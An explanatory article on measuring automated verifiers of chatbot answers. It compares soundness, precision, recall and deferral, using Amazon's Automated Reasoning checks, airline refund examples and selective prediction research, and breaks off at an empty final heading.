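# Soundness, recall and deferral in automated verification of chatbot answers

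## What a verifier decides and how its errors are counted

An automated verifier is a program that checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. It either approves the answer or withholds approval, and an unapproved answer goes back for rewriting or on to a human. Companies add this check because the large language models behind current chatbots sometimes produce false statements that read well. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of an airline whose chatbot helps service staff with refund rules. If the chatbot wrongly says a customer is eligible for a refund, the airline may face legal trouble and lose the customer's trust.

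Some verifiers are language models instructed to judge another model's answer, and others are smaller models that score how well a source document supports a claim. Amazon's verifier, which An and colleagues describe, translates the answer into formal logic and passes it to a solver, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Whatever the method, some verifiers rarely approve a wrong answer but also fail to approve most correct ones. Whether such a verifier is worth using depends partly on what happens to the answers it holds back, and partly on which of several similar-sounding measures a company looks at.

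### One answer on its way to a passenger

Airline rules are a common test case. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, demonstrated its verifier on a ticket policy, and An and colleagues tested theirs on Ryanair's refund rules. In one of their questions, a passenger asks whether she can have a refund for a flight that operated but that the airline did not let her board. The answer being tested is yes.

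The verifier splits this exchange into premises (the flight operated, the passenger did not travel, the reason was denied boarding) and a conclusion (she is eligible). It would approve the answer if the conclusion followed from the policy's rules, but it finds two rules in conflict. One rule, taken from a broad statement at the start of the policy, refuses a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. The other grants a refund to passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The policy lists exceptions to its opening statement further down, but the formal version of that statement omits them. The verifier therefore treats the passenger's situation as impossible and withholds approval, although the answer looks correct to anyone who reads the whole policy.

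According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the checks only return findings, and the company's own application decides what to do next. If an answer is valid, the application sends it to the user. For most other findings, it gives a language model the original answer, the finding and the relevant rules, asks for a rewrite, and runs the same check on the new version. AWS advises a hard limit on this loop, typically two to five rounds, after which the application sends either a default message or the best version with a warning. When the facts in the question seem to contradict each other, as they did here, AWS recommends asking the user to clarify. An and colleagues also mention referring the user to a customer support agent.

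From here on, revision means rewriting an unapproved answer and checking it again. Deferral means sending a human an answer that is still unapproved. A default message counts as neither, because nobody looks at the answer.

### Four outcomes

An answer is correct or wrong, and the verifier approves it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes, two of which are errors. A false approval (a false positive) is a wrong answer that the verifier approves, and a false rejection (a false negative) is a correct answer that it does not approve. If the denied-boarding answer is correct, it was a false rejection.

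Evaluators have to decide where to draw the line between correct and wrong answers. AWS has a category for answers that hold under some conditions and fail under others, for instance because they omit a requirement. Its documentation describes such an answer as incomplete but "not wrong", and still advises rewriting it. An and colleagues count these answers as invalid in their benchmark, so approving one is a false approval. A company that accepted incomplete answers would count the same approval as correct.

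A valid result from AWS covers only the claims that the system could translate into logic. If the answer also contains a wrong sentence that the system could not translate, the customer receives a wrong answer marked as approved.

A verifier can withhold approval without having found a mistake. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that fills in product details for online catalogues and uses a language model as a pass-or-fail judge. The judge failed values when the evidence was thin or ambiguous, as well as when it contradicted them outright. Of the cases where human reviewers disagreed with the judge, 87.8% were correct values that it had failed. The reviewers confirmed 98.4% of the values it passed.

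### The measures and how they fit together

Three rates are enough to calculate the others. The base rate, v, is the share of the chatbot's answers that are correct before any check. Recall, r, is the share of correct answers that the verifier approves. The false-approval rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it approves. The base rate describes the chatbot and the questions people ask it, while the other two describe the verifier.

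Out of all answers, a share v is correct and the verifier approves a fraction r of those, which contributes vr. A share 1 − v is wrong and the verifier approves a fraction f of those, which contributes (1 − v)f. Adding the two gives the approval rate, A:

A = vr + (1 − v)f

Soundness, in Amazon's definition, is one minus the number of false approvals divided by all answers checked:

soundness = 1 − (1 − v)f

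Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct:

precision = vr / A

The deferral rate is the share of all answers that go to a human. If there is no revision and every unapproved answer goes to a human, then:

deferral rate = 1 − A

This last formula no longer holds when answers can be revised. The verifier approves some answers only on a later attempt, and a revision can make a wrong answer correct or a correct one wrong, so the deferral rate has to be measured by counting deferrals after the final round.

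Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. The verifier has a recall of 30% and a false-approval rate of 2%, and no answers are revised.

| | Approved | Deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Total | 244 | 756 | 1,000 |

Soundness is 1 − 4/1,000, or 99.6%. Precision is 240/244, or 98.4%. The deferral rate is 75.6%. Of the 756 deferred answers that go to agents, 560 (about 74%) are correct. That is close to the 80% that would be correct if agents received every answer without a verifier, so in this example a withheld approval is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

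Soundness and precision are both calculated from the same four false approvals, divided by different totals. One minus soundness equals A multiplied by one minus precision (0.244 × 0.0164 = 0.004). An and colleagues explain that precision is the chance that an approved answer is right, while one minus soundness is the chance that any incoming request will end in a wrong approval. They chose soundness after feedback from their customers, who run chatbots across thousands of interactions a day and want to know how often the whole service will make a mistake. Precision is more useful to a passenger who has received an approved answer. In the invented example, her answer has a 1.6% chance of being wrong, four times the operator's 0.4% rate of wrong approvals across all requests.

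Research on selective classification, which studies models that may decline to make a prediction, uses other names for the same two quantities. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the error rate among accepted predictions selective risk, which corresponds to one minus precision. Their generalized risk is the share of all cases in which a wrong prediction is accepted, which corresponds to one minus soundness. Coverage, the share of cases accepted, is the approval rate. Traub and colleagues consider selective risk suitable for telling a patient how far to trust an accepted diagnosis. They prefer generalized risk for comparing whole systems across many acceptance thresholds, because it does not assume that the selection has already happened.

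Soundness and precision both depend on the base rate, even when the verifier stays the same. If only 500 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the verifier above would approve 150 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and soundness would fall to 99.0% and precision to 93.8%. If 950 were correct, it would approve 285 correct answers and 1 wrong one, and soundness would be 99.9% and precision 99.7%. A soundness or precision figure measured on one chatbot therefore does not apply to another unless their base rates are similar.

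The invented numbers are plausible. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests a verifier that checks single claims against documents and can abstain when its confidence is low. When it had to rule on every claim, 84.1% of the claims it labeled supported really were, and its false-verification rate was 23.2%. At the strictest confidence setting, those figures improved to 97.1% and 2.1%, but the verifier ruled on only 35.2% of claims. These results are only loosely comparable to the example, because the 35.2% includes claims the verifier rejected as well as those it approved, and the 97.1% and 2.1% exclude claims on which it abstained.

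### Why soundness needs a second measure

The formula for soundness does not include recall. A verifier with a false-approval rate of 2% has a soundness of 99.6% on the invented chatbot whether it approves 30% or 90% of the correct answers.

A verifier that approves nothing has r = 0 and f = 0, so its soundness is 1 − (1 − v) × 0 = 1, a perfect score at any base rate. But it also defers every answer, so the airline gets no use from the chatbot. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention" and report recall beside it.

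A less extreme verifier can also score well on soundness and still be useless. One that ignores the content of the answers and approves 2% of them at random would, on average, approve 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones out of the 1,000. Its soundness would be 99.6%, the same as that of the verifier in the table, but its precision would be only 80%, the base rate of correct answers.

Precision distinguishes the random verifier from a useful one, but soundness and precision together are still not enough. A verifier that approved one correct answer out of 1,000 and nothing else would score 100% on both. Only recall or the approval rate would show how few answers it approves.

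A high base rate of correct answers can also raise a verifier's soundness score. To reach a soundness target s, a verifier needs a false-approval rate of at most (1 − s)/(1 − v), where v is the share of answers the chatbot gets right. For a 99% target, the limit is 5% when the chatbot is right 80% of the time and 2% when it is right half the time. When the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the limit is 100%, so a verifier that approved everything would meet the target.

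### Soundness in logic and in neighbouring fields

An and colleagues say that the concept of soundness in logic inspired their measure, but the logical concept is much stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a deductive system is sound if every argument derivable in it is valid, which means that no deduction in it leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Soundness in this sense covers every possible deduction, so a single counterexample refutes it. Amazon's soundness is a frequency in a sample of answers, so it is still 99.6% with four false approvals in a thousand.

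The two senses of soundness do share the weakness just described. A deductive system in which nothing can be derived is sound, because it contains no invalid deductions. Logicians pair soundness with completeness, the converse property that every valid argument is derivable. Recall has a similar role for a verifier, though like a verifier's soundness, it is measured as a rate.

Both senses of soundness can apply to a verifier built on logic. *Position* (2026) argues that a system which translates a proposal into formal language and passes it to a sound symbolic checker keeps the final check sound, whereas soundness is probabilistic when a learned model is the judge. This is right about the checker, but the checker's proof concerns the formal statement. When a language model has done the translating, that statement may not match what the chatbot told the customer or what the policy says. The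 whole verifier can therefore approve some wrong answers even though the checker is sound in the logician's sense.

A third usage comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a verifier questions a prover, often over several rounds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, defines soundness as an upper bound on the probability of accepting a false claim. If a false claim passes one round with probability q, the bound after T rounds is q to the power T. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) adds that the bound must hold even when the prover tries to cheat. Since this kind of soundness depends only on how false claims are handled, its nearest equivalent here is a low false-approval rate. The invented verifier approves 4 of 200 wrong answers, so a reader used to interactive proofs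 might put its soundness at 98%, whereas Amazon's formula gives 99.6%. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), which tests whether a model's output follows its instructions, uses the word even more loosely, measuring soundness by false positives and completeness by false negatives.

### Four starting points

Two more terms concern the 756 answers that go to an agent. The break-even ratio is the number of deferrals that one false approval must count as for two ways of handling answers to be equally bad. Utilisation is the review work arriving per hour divided by the work the reviewers can do per hour. For example, reviewers who can handle 100 deferrals an hour and receive 80 have a utilisation of 80%.

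People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether the verifier is worth using. Some put soundness first and accept low recall to keep wrong approvals rare across the whole service, as An and colleagues do with their target of at least 99%. Others set a ceiling on the error rate among approved answers and then approve as many as that ceiling allows, an approach similar to that of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A third group weighs the harm from one kind of error against the harm from the other, building on a trade-off between error and rejection that *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. A fourth group starts from the number of answers that reviewers can read properly, which does not grow just because machines produce more, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out about human review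 of AI-written code.

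## The case for soundness first: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon is the clearest example of a company that puts soundness first and accepts low recall in exchange. AWS sells its verifier as Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that companies can attach to a language model. It released a preview in December 2024 and the full version in August 2025. In November 2025, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, posted a preprint about the system. The paper by An and colleagues is a later version of that preprint, with a larger test set and newer models for comparison.

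### From a policy document to logical rules

A company first uploads a document, such as an airline's refund terms or a staff handbook. The system splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements that have a clear logical meaning. The model writes each statement as a rule in SMT-LIB, a standard notation that solvers can read, and declares variables for what the rule mentions. For example, a sentence granting parental leave to full-time staff after a year becomes a rule with three variables: whether the employee is full-time, how many months she has worked there, and whether she is eligible. If a rule is malformed, the system returns the error to the model for repair.

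Different passages may use different names for the same fee or deadline. The system compares the variables by meaning, merges those that match, and renames any that share a name but mean different things. An and colleagues call the combined rules and variables the policy model. The system built a policy model with 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

Every variable has an English description, which the system uses to match a customer's words to the rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, these descriptions are the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of an employee's length of service doesn't specify that the unit is months, the system may fail to convert "2 years" to 24.

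The language model can misread the document, so the company can check the policy model before using it. An and colleagues call this step vetting. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Staff who cannot read SMT-LIB can inspect the rules in English produced from templates, without a language model, and can run test questions with known answers. AWS also supplies a fidelity report that links each rule to the sentences in the document that support it. Vetting is optional, and An and colleagues skipped it in their main test.

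### Translating the answer three times

An and colleagues explain the next stage using an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who receives a discount also pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in batches of five, at 60 cents for each dollar of credit, and use them for up to half of the final admission fee. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the total the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she does not have enough money.

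A language model translates this exchange into premises (the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, she has $35.40) and a conclusion (she may not enter). Because a language model can mistranslate, the system has three of them translate the exchange separately, which An and colleagues call redundant translation.

A solver then compares the three results and gives each pair of premises and conclusion a confidence score, which is the share of translations that support it. A translation supports the pair if it is consistent with the premises and implies that the conclusion holds whenever they do. Without the consistency condition, a translation that contradicted the premises would support every conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

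In the park example, all three translations agree, so the score is 3/3. If one model had concluded that the visitor may enter, the system would have returned two competing pairs with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The system requires 3/3 by default, so it would have accepted neither.

### Seven findings and one approval

Once the translations agree, the solver tests the claim against the policy model. In the table below, M is the policy model, P the premises and C the conclusion. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

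| Finding | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long to process | Over the token limit |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | Confidence below the threshold |
| NoTranslations | The model cannot express the text in the policy's variables | No translation |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | M ⊨ ¬P |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C |
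| Valid | The conclusion must be true | M ∧ P ⊨ C |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C |

The system considers the findings in this order. It must rule out Impossible before Valid because impossible premises would make any conclusion count as proven.

Only a Valid result counts as approval. When an answer contains several claims, AWS takes the worst finding as the overall result, so one doubtful claim is enough to hold back an otherwise correct answer. This is one reason to expect low recall on long answers.

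The finding for the park answer is Satisfiable, because the result depends on whether the visitor buys credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Rest of the fee, in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
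| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

She is 35 cents short without credits but has 6 cents to spare with them. The solver returns both scenarios to show the chatbot what its answer left out. Most customers would call the original answer wrong, since the visitor can get in if someone tells her about the credits. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the answer, both called it valid. Both models had assumed that the smaller discount would make the visit more expensive with credits.

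### The ConditionalQA test

An and colleagues based their main test on ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about policy documents, where answers often hold only under stated conditions. They used 391 questions with human-written answers, drawn from 59 documents, and made wrong answers by altering the correct ones. An answer became incomplete when they removed a necessary condition, false when they reversed its claim, and impossible when they merged contradictory conditions.

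The resulting test set has 563 items, of which 377 are correct. The other 186 are 112 false answers, 56 incomplete ones, 4 impossible ones and 14 answers to questions that the documents do not settle. Since language models can give different results on the same input, each verifier judged every item three times. That makes 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them on correct answers, so the base rate of correct answers is 67%.

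| Method | Soundness | False-approval rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correct approvals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% | 169 | 10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 317 | 27 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% | 75 | 1 |
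| Language-model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 622 | 49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 976 | 118 |

Accuracy here is the share of decisions in which the verifier either approved a correct answer or withheld approval from a wrong one. LINC, an earlier system, also translates text into logic for a solver. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received the policy document and definitions of the seven findings. SelfCheckGPT compares several sampled responses and treats inconsistency as a sign of error.

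Of the systems that An and colleagues compared, only LINC and their own Automated Reasoning checks reached the 99% soundness target. LINC made only one false approval, but it could not formalise the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. Those failures count as answers it did not approve, so they cannot lower its soundness. Automated Reasoning checks failed this way only 5 times and approved more than twice as many correct answers as LINC.

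The 99% soundness target allows 16 false approvals in 1,689 decisions. The strictest setting, which requires all three translations to agree, made 10. A looser setting, which requires two of the three to agree, made 14 and approved 191 correct answers, giving 99.2% soundness and 16.9% recall. An and colleagues say they use recall to choose between methods that keep soundness high, and by that rule the looser setting is slightly better. But it was only two false approvals from the limit, and in the preprint, where Bayless and colleagues used 522 items and 1,566 decisions, its soundness was 98.7%, below the target.

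The strictest setting scored about the same in the preprint, with 99.2% soundness, 15.6% recall and 13 false approvals. But the preprint did not include LINC, and it said existing approaches could not reach 99% soundness. The later version, in which LINC scores 99.9%, drops that claim. The preprint also gave the formula for soundness but defined it in words as the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid, which is precision. A reader relying on that definition would have thought that 99.2% of the approved content was valid, when the figure was 92.6%.

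The comparison also depends on the judge model. A single judge using Claude Sonnet 3.7 made 81 false approvals in the preprint's 1,566 decisions. In the later test, a single judge using Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 35 in 1,689, but its recall also fell, from 53.5% to 35.4%. When An and colleagues required three judges to agree, they got 30 false approvals, 98.2% soundness and 32.4% recall. The three judges missed the soundness target by less than one percentage point and approved more than twice as many correct answers as Amazon's verifier did. A newer judge model could plausibly reach the target.

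Another experiment raises doubts about how much of the soundness comes from the solver. An and colleagues gave the three judges the rules extracted from the policy instead of the policy document. On the preprint's test set, the judges made 18 false approvals and 259 correct ones, compared with 13 and 163 for Automated Reasoning checks. Restating a policy as explicit rules may therefore provide part of the benefit even when a language model does the reasoning. The evidence is mixed, because the judges made 37 false approvals when given both the rules and the document, more than the 26 they made with the document alone.

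### What agreement between translations can and cannot catch

Moving from one translation to three removed 17 of the 27 false approvals and 148 of the 317 correct ones. Soundness rose and recall fell because the system withholds approval if one of the three models translates a sentence differently, even if the other two translated it correctly.

*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for requiring agreement. Hou and colleagues had a language model write ten logical translations of each input and grouped the equivalent ones. The largest group was likely to contain the correct translation when it held most of the ten, but was less reliable when the translations were spread more evenly. The team, three of whom work at AWS, still describe accurate translation into logic as a fundamental challenge for this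 kind of system.

Agreement helps most when translators make different mistakes. With one translation, the verifier approved 4.8% of wrong answers. If three translations had failed independently at that rate, all three would have failed together on about one in 9,000 wrong answers. The test had 558 decisions on wrong answers, so it would probably have produced no false approvals, but it produced 10. The translations must therefore have shared some errors, or the rules themselves were wrong.

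Both explanations are plausible. All three models work from the same variable descriptions, so a vague description can mislead them in the same way. Translation errors can also follow patterns. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which had language models translate legal text for a solver, found that the errors fell into a few recurring types. Redundant translation at this stage applies only to the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, so even if all three translations are correct, they will still be tested against any wrong rule in the policy model.

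Clark and Katz (2026) argue more broadly in *FOL-Proof* that handing the reasoning to a solver moves the language model's errors to the translation rather than removing them. Their system checks the translation without using a second language model. It derives possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar, and accepts a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. The system abstains where the grammar cannot settle the matter. Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy on the cases where it does not abstain, but on logical reasoning benchmarks, not customer policies.

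### Why Amazon accepts low recall

An and colleagues count wrong approvals across the whole service, as their customers prefer. They intend the verifier for regulated industries, where a false statement such as "you qualify at 0% interest" can do widespread harm. They borrow their target from safety-critical engineering, where engineers often measure reliability in "nines" (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three).

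If a service handled 10,000 answers a day with the same mix of correct and wrong answers as the test, Automated Reasoning checks at the strictest setting would approve about 1,000 correct answers and 59 wrong ones, and hold back the other 8,940. SelfCheckGPT would approve about 5,780 correct answers and 700 wrong ones, and hold back 3,520. An operator who is liable for every wrong answer that reaches a customer therefore has a reason to prefer Automated Reasoning checks.

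An and colleagues do not count the 8,940 as errors, because these answers can still be revised or deferred. Low recall therefore means, in their words, "more deferrals, not more failures". They add that approved answers are reliable enough to reduce the work of review. They also report that three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46% on real company policies.

The argument is strongest where it compares the two errors. A wrong answer that the verifier approves goes straight to the customer, and nobody has a reason to look at it again, but a correct answer that the verifier holds back may still reach the customer later. An and colleagues also say that false approvals are far worse than false rejections in safety-critical domains, but they state this as a premise and do not estimate how bad either error is.

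Whether a deferral counts as a failure depends on what happens next. If the customer gives up waiting, or an overworked agent approves everything in the queue, holding back the answer has done harm or achieved nothing. In the test, the verifier approved only 10.6% of answers before any revision, and of the 1,510 decisions in which it withheld approval, 962 (64%) concerned correct answers. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, raises a similar concern about Amazon's system and a verifier for AI-written code. He writes that people must still handle a significant share of cases that fail verification without being clearly wrong, and that programmers who work quickly with AI tend to accept every change by default. His subject is code security, so his remark about programmers may not apply to customer support agents.

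Amazon's approach has another advantage that none of the scores measure. When the finding is Valid, Invalid or Impossible, the system returns the rules behind it, so an outsider could check the result with a separate theorem prover. AWS recommends that companies log the supporting rules for each approved answer for audits. Language-model judges can also explain their verdicts, but in the park example two of them gave convincing explanations for a wrong verdict.

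### What vetting changed at an airline

An and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy to test the effect of vetting, comparing an automatically generated policy model with one that people had revised. The 62 test items were sentences copied from the policy, question-and-answer pairs that a language model generated, and pairs that three people wrote. People decided which items were correct.

| Policy model | Correct approvals (of 44) | False approvals (of 18) | Soundness | Recall |
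|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| Vetted | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Soundness and recall both improved, whereas requiring more translations to agree had raised soundness but lowered recall. Vetting can improve both because it corrects the rules themselves. A missing exception can cause the verifier to reject correct answers, as in the denied-boarding case, and a rule that is too generous can cause it to approve wrong ones.

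Some of the revisions needed a person to decide what the policy meant. The policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but not whether this applies only to those who then decided not to travel. It is also unclear about what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. In the preprint, Bayless and colleagues argue that no language model can settle such questions, because only people with authority over the policy can say what it was intended to mean.

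The study has only 62 items, so a single false approval lowers soundness to 98.4%, and only a perfect record could meet the 99% target. The people revising the policy also had access to about two thirds of the items, and An and colleagues report only a combined result, without a separate one for the third that they held out. The published false-approval rate for the unvetted model is 8.7%, although 2 of 18 is 11.1%. The improvement in recall is still substantial, but the vetted system failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

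The revisions for one airline's refund policy took several person-hours. A company can reuse the result for every later question, so the effort per answer becomes small on a busy service. Long documents will be harder to vet. The preprint warns that policies of several hundred pages can produce hundreds or thousands of rules, and any change to the policy would mean checking at least some of them again.

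### What a Valid finding leaves open

A Valid finding means that the conclusion follows from the policy model if the premises are true, but the system does not check whether they are. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid.

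The method also suits some policies better than others. An and colleagues list several features that are difficult to formalise without human help: numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and implied time limits. In guidance for financial firms, AWS says that automated reasoning needs precise rules and does not suit subjective decisions. A policy that allows refunds "in exceptional circumstances" would be hard to check unless someone first wrote down what counts as exceptional. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because it requires three calls to a language model.

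An and colleagues created most of the wrong answers in the main test by mechanically removing conditions, reversing claims and merging contradictions. They acknowledge that these changes may not resemble real chatbot mistakes. A chatbot might invent a plausible fee or confuse two similar rules, and the test does not measure how often the verifier would approve such an answer.

The ConditionalQA policies are also easier than many real ones. According to the preprint, they are small and self-contained, and the automatic process turns them into high-quality policy models without review. On the Ryanair policy, the same process produced a model that did not meet the soundness target.

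Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison exactly because the modified test set is not public, although the original ConditionalQA dataset and Amazon's service are available. The verifier's developers also chose the test, adapted several of the competing systems and wrote the judge's prompt. None of this suggests that the figures are wrong, but nobody outside the project can check which answers the verifier wrongly approved.

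### The advertised 99%

AWS's advertising makes a much broader claim than the paper does. In December 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a language model's response is accurate. At the full release, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the figure that month in a blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and again in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). None of the three announcements that give the 99% figure describes a test behind it.

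In the paper, the strictest setting has a soundness of 99.4% and an accuracy of 42.4%. A verifier that approved every answer would have an accuracy of 67%, because 67% of the answers in the test were correct. Accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier that withholds approval on purpose, and An and colleagues do not use it to argue for theirs, but AWS uses the word when describing the checks to customers.

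The phrase "detecting correct responses" matches the results less well. In ordinary usage, a system that detects 99% of correct responses has a recall of 99%, but this one had a recall of 14.9%. The advertised figure may refer to soundness, the only measure on which this system reached 99% in the main test. It could also come from an unpublished test on a vetted policy, and "up to" would allow AWS to quote its best result.

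The company's technical documentation is more careful than its announcements. It says that language models do the translation, which "may contain errors", and that the mathematical guarantee applies only if the translation is correct. A customer who read only the announcements could reasonably expect the verifier to approve nearly all correct answers. When it did not, the customer would need a much larger support team than planned.

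## The case for a guarantee on the answers that are approved

A passenger who receives an approved answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. At the strictest setting in Amazon's test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or about one in 18. Some people think a company should first set a limit on the share of approved answers that are wrong, and then approve as many answers as it can within that limit.

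### One in 18, or six in a thousand

An and colleagues reply that the operator is asking about all requests, and that about six in a thousand of these ended in a wrong approval at the strictest setting. An operator needs this rate to estimate how many complaints a day's traffic will bring, or to decide whether the whole service is safe enough to launch.

Precision is the right measure for decisions about approved answers. A support agent needs it to decide whether to read an answer out without looking up the rule, and a manager needs it to decide whether reviewers can skip approved answers. An and colleagues write that staff can rely on an effective guardrail because "when it reports an answer as valid, it actually is", and that a soundness of 99.4% makes Valid findings reliable enough to reduce review. But soundness alone cannot support either claim, because it would still be 99.4% if the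 verifier had approved none of the 169 correct answers.

The choice of measure also changes how the systems in Amazon's test compare:

| Method | Share of answers approved | Wrong, as a share of approved answers | Wrong approvals, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 4.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 10.6% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 20.4% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
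| Language-model judge with extended thinking | 39.7% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 64.8% | 10.8% | 7.0% |

The judge made 49 false approvals, nearly five times as many as Automated Reasoning checks at the strictest setting, but it also approved almost four times as many answers. If its approvals had been as precise as Amazon's, it would still have made about 37 false approvals. Most of the gap in soundness therefore comes from approving more answers, and the rest from lower precision. The judge is also more precise than Amazon's one-translation setting, while approving almost twice as many answers. A company that could tolerate 8% of approved answers being wrong would choose the judge, but one that wanted 1% would reject all five.

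*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports both measures for one experiment. Eleven language models answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and declined to answer when they rated their own knowledge as too low. The share of all questions they got wrong fell from 13.1% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9%, a cut of about a third. The share of answered questions they got wrong fell less, from 13.1% to 10.3%, a cut of about a fifth. The models declined about 12% of the questions. Declining that many at random would have cut errors across all questions to 11.5% without making any answer more reliable.

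### How the chatbot affects precision

The chatbot's effect on precision is easiest to see in odds, with v as the base rate, r as recall and f as the false-approval rate:

precision / (1 − precision) = v / (1 − v) × r / f

The left side is the odds that an approved answer is correct, and v / (1 − v) is the odds before the check. In Amazon's test, recall was 14.9% and the false-approval rate was 1.8%, so an approval multiplied the odds by about 8.3. The next table applies the same two rates to chatbots of different quality.

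| Base rate | Soundness | Precision | Wrong approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 1 in 9 |
| 67% (Amazon's test) | 99.4% | 94.4% | 1 in 18 |
| 80% | 99.6% | 97.1% | 1 in 34 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 1 in 160 |

Every row meets the 99% soundness target, but an approved answer from the worst chatbot is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as one from the best. To reach 99% precision, a chatbot would have to be right about 92% of the time before any check.

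These figures assume that recall and the false-approval rate stay the same when the chatbot changes, but they may not. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has probably stopped making the easy mistakes, and those that remain may be harder for the verifier to catch, especially if similar language models write the answer and translate it. If the false-approval rate rose to 10%, precision at the 95% base rate would be 96.6%. If it rose to about 17%, precision would be 94.4%, the same as in Amazon's test.

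The 1.8% also comes from a test with mostly artificial errors. Real mistakes could be easier to catch, and then the table would be too pessimistic. A company can find out only by labelling its own chatbot's answers as correct or wrong.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system scores each answer and releases only those that pass a threshold. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the error rate among released answers) against coverage (the share of answers released) at every possible threshold. If the score is good, the curve starts near zero and rises to the chatbot's overall error rate when the system releases every answer. *Trust but Verify* evaluates systems by their precision at a given coverage.

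In Amazon's verifier, the number of translations that must agree acts as a threshold. Raising this threshold from one to three cut coverage roughly in half, from 20.4% to 10.6%, but reduced selective risk by little more than a quarter, from 7.8% to 5.6%. Requiring even more translations to agree would probably leave too few approvals to be useful before the risk fell to 1%.

Other scores that rely on agreement have a similar weakness. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to a question vary. One model gave many wrong answers with almost no variation, so no threshold on this score could separate them from correct answers that were just as consistent. On biomedical questions, more than 15% of the answers released from another model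 were wrong at any useful coverage. Adding a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict correctness reduced the problem. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and the questions had short answers, so larger chatbots may behave differently.

A threshold on a model's stated confidence does not guarantee an error rate. In Şenol's experiment, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 88.5% to 88.8%. He treats the threshold as a setting to adjust by experiment, not as the probability that an answer is right.

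### From an observed error rate to a guarantee

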